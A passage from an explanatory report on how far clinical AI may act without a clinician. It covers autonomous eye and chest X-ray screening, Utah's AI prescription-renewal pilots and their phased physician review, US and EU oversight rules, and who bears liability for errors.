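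| Wrong predictions lead to unnecessary treatment | AI withholds doubtful predictions | Clinicians may leave more disease untreated |
| Clinician reviews cases that the AI handles better | Deferral | Confident AI errors never reach her |
| Wrong advice reaches the patient before anyone checks it | AI interviews the patient and a physician gives the advice | Her edits may not improve the AI's proposal |
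| Clinician and AI miss the same thing | Blinded random audit of unflagged cases | Rare errors require large samples |
| Clinician approves everything | Override rates with an audit of accepted cases | A low rate can also mean that the AI is accurate |
| Software changes after an update | Known test cases | They do not reflect changes in patients |
| Accuracy declines gradually or in one group | Performance tracking by site and patient group | True results may arrive months or years later |

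## Where AI may decide alone and who answers for its errors

Regulators have let AI decide without a clinician in only a few tasks, most of them narrow. Utah has gone further with a pilot that could eventually let software renew prescriptions by itself. If no doctor has looked at a case, responsibility for an error is harder to assign, and the law only partly settles it.

### Eye screening and normal chest X-rays

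In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now sold as LumineticsCore, the first device to screen for diabetic retinopathy without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's retinas. The software then recommends either seeing an eye specialist or returning for screening in 12 months. If the photographs are too poor, it gives no result.

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) tested the device in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. They enrolled 900 people with diabetes but no known retinopathy at 10 US primary care sites, and compared its readings with those of a specialist reading centre that had more detailed images of the same eyes. Sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity 90.7%, above the minimums of 85% and 82.5% set before the trial. If a clinic screened 1,000 people with diabetes, 100 of whom had the disease, the device would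 miss about 13 of the 100 and send about 84 people without it to a specialist.

Those errors are tolerable mainly because a person referred by mistake faces only an unnecessary eye examination, and a person the device misses should be screened again a year later, while the disease usually progresses slowly. The FDA limited the device to adults with diabetes not already diagnosed with retinopathy. It advised against using the device for patients with symptoms such as persistent vision loss, or for pregnant women, in whom the disease can progress quickly. The device doesn't check for other eye diseases, so a patient with a negative result may still have one.

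ChestLink, made by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European approval in 2022 to report some chest X-rays by itself. It signs off an image only if it is highly confident that nothing is abnormal, and passes all others to a radiologist, a form of deferral. *Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI* (Plesner et al., 2023) tested it on past X-rays of 1,529 patients from four Danish hospitals. Specialist chest radiologists had decided which images were abnormal.

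| | Abnormal | Normal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI would sign off | 10 | 120 | 130 |
| AI would pass to a radiologist | 1,090 | 309 | 1,399 |
| Total | 1,100 | 429 | 1,529 |

The AI caught 99.1% of the abnormal images, but 10 of the 130 it would have signed off, about one in 13, were abnormal. One of the 10 had a finding the researchers classed as critical. The proportion of wrong sign-offs was high because nearly three-quarters of these patients had an abnormal X-ray. If only 10% did, and the AI's sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about one sign-off in 280 would be wrong. The radiologists' original reports had recognised only 72% of the abnormal images, so the AI would probably have missed fewer of them than ordinary reporting did. But it would have saved little work, since radiologists would still have read more than nine in ten of the images.

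Each product is used to answer one question about one kind of image, and researchers can check the answer against a reference standard. Neither starts treatment. Prescribing is harder to limit in this way because the right decision can depend on blood tests, other medicines and symptoms the patient has not mentioned.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024. The office can agree with a company and the relevant regulator to temporarily waive particular state rules, so the state can learn whether those rules need changing. Its first agreement on prescriptions was with Doctronic, a company whose chatbot answers health questions and can connect users to a doctor by video.

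The terms are in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025. The software may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed clinician has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a drug or change a dose. A renewal works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
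2. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a newer prescription. If it finds one with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a clinician.
3. It asks about the reason for taking the drug, whether the drug works, side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illness and laboratory tests.
4. It compares the answers with clinical guidelines.
5. It sends the renewal to the pharmacy, or passes the case to a physician if the case is complex, the information conflicts or something seems unsafe.

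Patients can ask for a human physician at any point. Pharmacists can see from the label that a renewal came from an AI system, and they can send it back to a human physician. A second AI component also reviews every conversation. LLM reviewers have approved unsafe answers in other tests, so this safeguard is weaker than the pharmacist's check.

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* puts the number of drugs on the list at 191, including birth control and psychiatric medicines. The company left out all injectable drugs, and the agreement excludes controlled substances, such as opioids. Some drugs still on the list can be dangerous, including apixaban and rivaroxaban, which prevent blood clots. Too much can cause serious bleeding, and too little can leave a patient exposed to a stroke. The right dose can change as a patient's kidneys weaken, so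 renewing these drugs is routine only if somebody has checked that the dose is still right.

According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the state has since removed two drugs from the list: flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats, and butalbital, a sedative used in headache pills. In May, the office's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) examined whether the software should need access to the records of the patient's regular doctor, comparing the software's information with what clinicians normally have when they renew a prescription. The comparison is fair but incomplete, because a patient's own doctor may remember why she chose a particular dose, while the software can only ask the patient.

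### From full review to later audit

The agreement reduces human review in three phases.

| Phase | Patients | What physicians review | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every AI decision to renew | Before the pharmacy receives it |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every AI decision to renew | Afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals, plus escalated cases every quarter | Monthly, afterwards |

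The first phase has a human in the loop. The second and third both have a human on the loop, but they protect patients very differently. In the second, a physician reads every renewal soon after it is issued and can telephone a patient who has received the wrong drug. In the third, only 10% of renewals are sampled, so nine in ten bad renewals would go unread unless the patient, the pharmacist or the software flagged a problem.

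The signed agreement requires review of all cases in the second phase, whereas Fierce Healthcare describes a check on 10% of them. The agreement is the more reliable source because the state's later letter to the medical board also describes clinician review soon after each prescription.

The state has since made it harder to leave phase 1. According to the office's FAQ, the pilot would originally have moved on after 250 prescriptions in total. Now each group of medicines moves on separately, after 250 prescriptions in that group and with the office's approval. This is an improvement, because renewing allergy tablets safely is little evidence that the AI can renew blood thinners safely. Even so, if 250 renewals produced no serious errors, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% (roughly 3 ÷ 250, at 95% confidence). The agreement requires the company to track measures such as how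 often physicians agree with the AI, but sets no figure that the AI has to reach.

### What 91% and 97% agreement mean

In May 2026 Utah published a data sheet on the first five months of its AI prescribing pilot. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated 28% to a physician. Some press reports say physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals, and others say 97%. Both figures come from the data sheet but measure different things.

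The first reviewing physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, and a second physician then reviewed the case. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought the renewal was appropriate. The table shows these results per 100 requests.

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal, first physician agreed | About 66 |
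| AI recommended renewal, only the second physician agreed | About 4 |
| AI recommended renewal, neither physician agreed | About 2 |
| AI escalated the case, physician agreed | About 19 |
| AI escalated the case, physician thought it too cautious | About 9 |

The 91% figure summarizes physicians' agreement better than the 97% figure. The second physician reviewed only cases where the first had not agreed, so the second review could only raise the agreement rate or leave it unchanged. A second review of the other 91% might have produced new objections, which the 97% figure could not reflect. But the first physician's request for more information does not prove the AI wrong, and the second physician usually thought the request unnecessary.

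Neither figure measures safety. The reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged each renewal on information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a symptom, the history could still have looked complete, and the reviewer might well have agreed with the AI. Automation bias could raise agreement further. The published percentages also count requests, not what happened to patients afterwards.

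The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other. The rate at which physicians agree with each other would be a more useful standard than 100% agreement, since they differ on many renewals. To establish that rate, the state would need two physicians to judge the same randomly chosen cases without seeing the AI's answer or each other's. The slides also report that an independent evaluation has begun.

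About three months after the pilot launched, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* web page reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with physicians as minor to moderate. Outside testers who tried to misuse the software had found weaknesses, though the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefit, which is a large gap because the case for the pilot depends on people getting medicines they would otherwise go without.

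### The medical board's objections

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) wrote to the office on 20 April to recommend that the state suspend the pilot immediately. It had learned of the agreement only after patients could use the system. The board argued that each prescription renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and interactions, and ask whether the drug still works, so it rejected the idea that renewal is an administrative task. Patients who skip this review may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

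The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, and that the software had to ask about the same things a physician would. Their main point was that a physician was still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy. They offered to share data with the board and involve it in judging future proposals. They also pointed out that the board should have agreed on its letter in a public meeting.

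The reply is a good answer to the claim that patients were in immediate danger, but it does not answer the board's objection to the second phase, because that phase removes physician approval. Whether a renewal is clerical work or a small consultation is disputed, and the answer depends on the patient. Someone who has taken the same thyroid tablet for ten years and had a normal blood test last month may need only the tablet, but someone with failing kidneys needs the consultation.

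The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, also wrote to the board in June to urge safeguards that preserve physician oversight. John Whyte of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that medicine is also about "judgment, context, and accountability". The office and the board have since set up a joint working group.

Medical Economics (2026) reported at the launch that the AI could renew some prescriptions without a physician's approval. The agreement allows this, but according to Fierce Healthcare, the pilot was still in phase 1 seven months later and physicians were approving every renewal. The first term ran until October 2026, and the office's FAQ describes any continuation as a new decision and does not record one. The available results are therefore evidence about AI supervised by physicians, and give no direct evidence about AI renewing prescriptions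 alone.

### The acne programme and other pilots

In September 2026 Utah extended its experiment to new prescriptions. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes an app from Nolla Health that assesses acne from the patient's answers and photographs of the face, then chooses a cream or gel from a fixed set of treatments. Unlike Doctronic's software, the app has to make a diagnosis, but the possible harm is smaller. According to the state's FAQ, it may prescribe only treatments applied to the skin, such as tretinoin and clindamycin, and must block or escalate patients who are under 18, pregnant or breastfeeding, or have severe acne.

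For the first 100 patients, a physician approves each prescription beforehand. For the next 500, the AI prescribes by itself and a physician reviews the prescriptions daily. After that, physicians review a sample every week. The office's FAQ is stricter about the first stage, which requires approval by two independent physicians, but has less frequent reviews later, first weekly and then a monthly audit of at least 10%. To leave the first stage, the AI must agree with physicians at least 95% of the time and must not miss any case it should have blocked. The FAQ also requires a return to full review after a severe adverse event. In both accounts the programme begins with a human in the loop, and in early October it was only a few weeks old.

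Nolla Health reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its AI's recommendations in real cases. As in the Doctronic pilot, this figure measures agreement, not whether patients' skin improved.

Utah has also authorised Legion Health to use AI to renew psychiatric medicines. The Utah Department of Commerce excludes antipsychotics and benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) from the pilot, and the AI must hand over to a clinician if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania or pregnancy. These rules are sensible, but the handover works only if the AI recognises the danger. A patient might hide suicidal thoughts from a chatbot, as they might on a form, but a doctor who knows the patient might notice.

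### What US regulators allow

Utah can set aside its own rules but not federal ones. The Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that neither state nor federal law technically lets an AI program handle prescriptions, and that the FDA had signalled it did not plan to intervene. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the acne app raises the same problem, asking whether it is a medical device, whether it needs FDA review, and whether only a licensed human may prescribe. A regulator's decision not to act leaves these questions open, and a later administration could decide differently.

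Federal law exempts decision-support software from regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work with medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline, and it must support a health professional, not a patient. The professional must also be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, so that she does not have to rely mainly on the software.

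In January 2026 the FDA issued new guidance on how it applies these conditions. Its 2022 guidance had treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation rather than a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. For example, a program that reads a patient's record and recommends one antibiotic could reach hospitals without FDA review, provided the doctor can see why it recommended that drug.

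The exemption thus substitutes the doctor's check for the regulator's. That is reasonable if the doctor can judge the recommendation. But in experiments, doctors often followed wrong advice they were free to reject, and an explanation of a biased model did not protect them. The exemption requires the software to make independent review possible, but it does not require anyone to show that doctors carry out the review or catch errors when they do.

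The exemption does not apply to software that acts alone, because no professional reviews the recommendation. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper that rates devices by their autonomy and the harm they could cause. The paper is meant to collect comments and is not policy, so companies cannot rely on it or violate it.

The idea is still useful because autonomy and harm vary independently. The table applies both criteria to the products in this section. The judgements of harm are illustrative and are not the FDA's.

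| Decision | Autonomy | Possible harm from an error |
|---|---|---|
| Refer a patient for an eye examination | AI decides alone | Usually a year's delay or an unneeded visit |
| Sign off a chest X-ray as normal | AI decides alone on the clearest images | A missed tumour or collapsed lung |
| Prescribe an acne cream (first stage) | Physician approves each case | Usually irritated skin |
| Renew a blood thinner (phase 1) | Physician approves each case | Bleeding or stroke |
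| Renew a blood thinner (phase 3) | AI decides alone, with a sample audited | Bleeding or stroke |

The last two rows describe the same software and the same drug. A regulator that looked only at the software's capabilities would treat both rows alike, and one that looked only at autonomy would treat the blood thinner in phase 3 like the eye examination. Utah's drug list has the weakness of looking only at autonomy, since every drug on it originally moved through the phases together.

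### The EU's duty of human oversight

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI so that people can effectively oversee it while it is in use. The people overseeing it must be able to understand its limits, notice malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, override it and stop it. Under the law, they should also be aware of the danger of automation bias. Most AI that needs an outside body's approval as a medical device counts as high-risk, and this would include software such as ChestLink.

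The duty does not yet apply to AI in medical devices. Under the amended timetable, it starts on 2 August 2028, a year later than the original law provided. It starts on 2 December 2027 for some other high-risk systems, including software that sorts emergency patients by urgency.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires oversight to match the system's risk, autonomy and setting, but it does not require a human in the loop. A hospital could therefore let software sign off normal X-rays if someone competent monitored its performance and could switch it off. It is unclear how anyone will prove that such oversight is effective. Patients are protected only if errors are caught, yet a stop button satisfies the wording more easily than evidence that radiologists catch half of the AI's errors.

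### The clinician as guarantor

Toro-Tobon and colleagues argue in *The BMJ* that the clinician in the loop has become the guarantor of systems that no clinician can check. In their view, a doctor's signature reassures regulators, hospitals and patients that someone has verified the AI's output, but the doctor has neither the time nor the information to do so and takes the blame if the output is wrong.

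Much of the evidence on AI errors supports this. A doctor who sees one patient at a time cannot tell that a risk score is biased, that an X-ray model relies on a shortcut, or that the supplier changed the software overnight. When she signs off in these cases, she vouches for something she could not check. The argument is weaker for errors visible in the individual case. A doctor can recognise an antibiotic the patient is allergic to, and the Moscow radiologists dismissed nearly all of the AI's false alarms of brain haemorrhage.

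Under Utah's agreement with Doctronic, every renewal carries the name of a licensed physician. Once the pilot reaches its second phase, she will not have seen the renewal when the pharmacy fills it. The state recognises the problem, because the agreement protects her from discipline by the licensing division if she only lent her name and had no contact with the patient. The FAQ still tells the public that "the licensing standards that apply to them are untouched". The standards may be unchanged on paper, but the state has agreed not to enforce some of them against the only physician whose name the patient can see.

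Provider groups want developers to take more responsibility. The American Medical Association's policy is that companies selling autonomous AI are best placed to manage liability for its failures, and should accept that liability and insure against it. The maker of LumineticsCore has done so. This follows from the device's autonomy, since a clinic that buys an eye screening device because it has no eye specialist cannot be expected to correct the diagnosis.

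The case for leaving final responsibility with clinicians is stronger where they still make the decision. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, supported leaving it with them in 2024. A doctor who knows she will answer for a decision has a reason to read the AI's draft before signing it. If the developer alone were liable, she could approve every draft without legal risk. She also chooses whether to use the tool for a particular patient, which the developer cannot control, and she may know facts that no one gave the software. The patient can ask her for an explanation, and a licensing board can act on a complaint.

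These are good reasons to hold doctors responsible for errors they could have caught, but not for other errors. Making a doctor liable for a hidden fault in a model doesn't help her find it, and might only make her reject good advice. It would be fairer to hold each party responsible for what it controls. The doctor would answer for ignoring a recorded allergy, the hospital for installing software without testing it on its own patients or for allowing 30 seconds per review, and the developer for faults in the model and false claims about it. Even if AI alone eventually does better than AI with a supervising doctor, patients will still need to know which of these three to turn to about an error.

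This division will be hard to apply when several failures combine. Suppose the AI misses that a patient's kidneys have weakened because its developer never trained it to check for this. The hospital already knew of a similar case, and a tired doctor approved the renewal in five seconds. The developer, the hospital and the doctor could each blame the others. The hospital's records of what the software displayed and how long the doctor looked at it would then matter as much as the medical notes.

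### Liability for following or rejecting advice

A US patient who sues a doctor for negligence generally has to show that her care fell below the standard of a reasonable doctor and caused the harm. Following an AI is not in itself a defence. In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) worked out how these rules would apply when the AI recommends either standard or unusual care. The table gives the cases in which the patient is harmed.

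| AI's advice | What the doctor does | Is she likely to be liable? |
|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which is right for this patient | Rejects it | Yes |
| Standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Unusual care, which is right for this patient | Rejects it and gives standard care | No |
| Unusual care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |

In every row, the law protects the doctor who gives standard care, whether or not the AI was right. AI is therefore legally safest for her when it confirms what she would have done anyway, and she has little reason to accept unusual advice, even though it might help most. But the standard can change. If most radiologists come to use an AI that finds small haemorrhages, working without it could eventually count as negligence.

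Juries may not follow the table exactly. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) asked 2,000 US adults to judge imaginary cases. Participants judged doctors more favourably for accepting the AI's advice to give standard care than for rejecting it. But when the AI recommended unusual care, doctors who rejected the advice gained no similar advantage.

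Rejecting a correct AI warning may be particularly hard to defend. In *Randomized Study of the Impact of AI on Perceived Legal Liability for Radiologists* (2025), Bernstein and colleagues described a radiologist who had missed a serious finding, and they varied what the AI had found.

| Participants who sided with the patient | AI also missed it | AI found it, radiologist did not |
|---|---|---|
| Brain bleed | 50.0% | 72.9% |
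| Lung cancer | 63.5% | 78.7% |

The radiologist made the same mistake in both columns. The participants were not a real jury and heard no expert witnesses, but the direction of the result is plausible, because a recorded warning makes the mistake look avoidable in hindsight. In the German PRAIM study, radiologists rejected 1,156 warnings. Most may have been false alarms, but any of those rejections would look damning in court if the patient was later found to have cancer.

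A radiologist who fears this could recall everyone the AI flags. Her legal risk would fall, but patients would lose the benefit of her judgement and have more unnecessary tests. A hospital could reduce the pressure on her by recording why she dismissed a warning and keeping evidence of how often the tool's warnings are wrong. Lawyers on both sides of a lawsuit would then argue about the tool's known rate of false alarms rather than the one warning that proved correct.

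Patients harmed by autonomous AI may have no negligent doctor to sue, so their claim would be against the company or the clinic. Product liability law can help, because the patient has to prove that the product was defective but not always that the company was careless. US courts have been reluctant to treat software as a product, but the EU's new Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a court can order the company to disclose evidence, and in some cases can presume a defect if the technology makes it too difficult to prove.

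In Utah, patients keep their ordinary right to sue. Companies in the pilots must carry malpractice insurance that covers errors by the AI, or insure themselves, and according to the office's FAQ, they may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. These rules make it more likely that money will be available to compensate an injured patient, but they don't settle whom the patient should sue. In a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary quoted by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford found the contract unclear about Doctronic's accountability if prescribing errors injure patients. The state later reported that it had updated the terms to clarify liability, but no court has yet had to decide who pays when an AI renews the wrong prescription under a physician's name.
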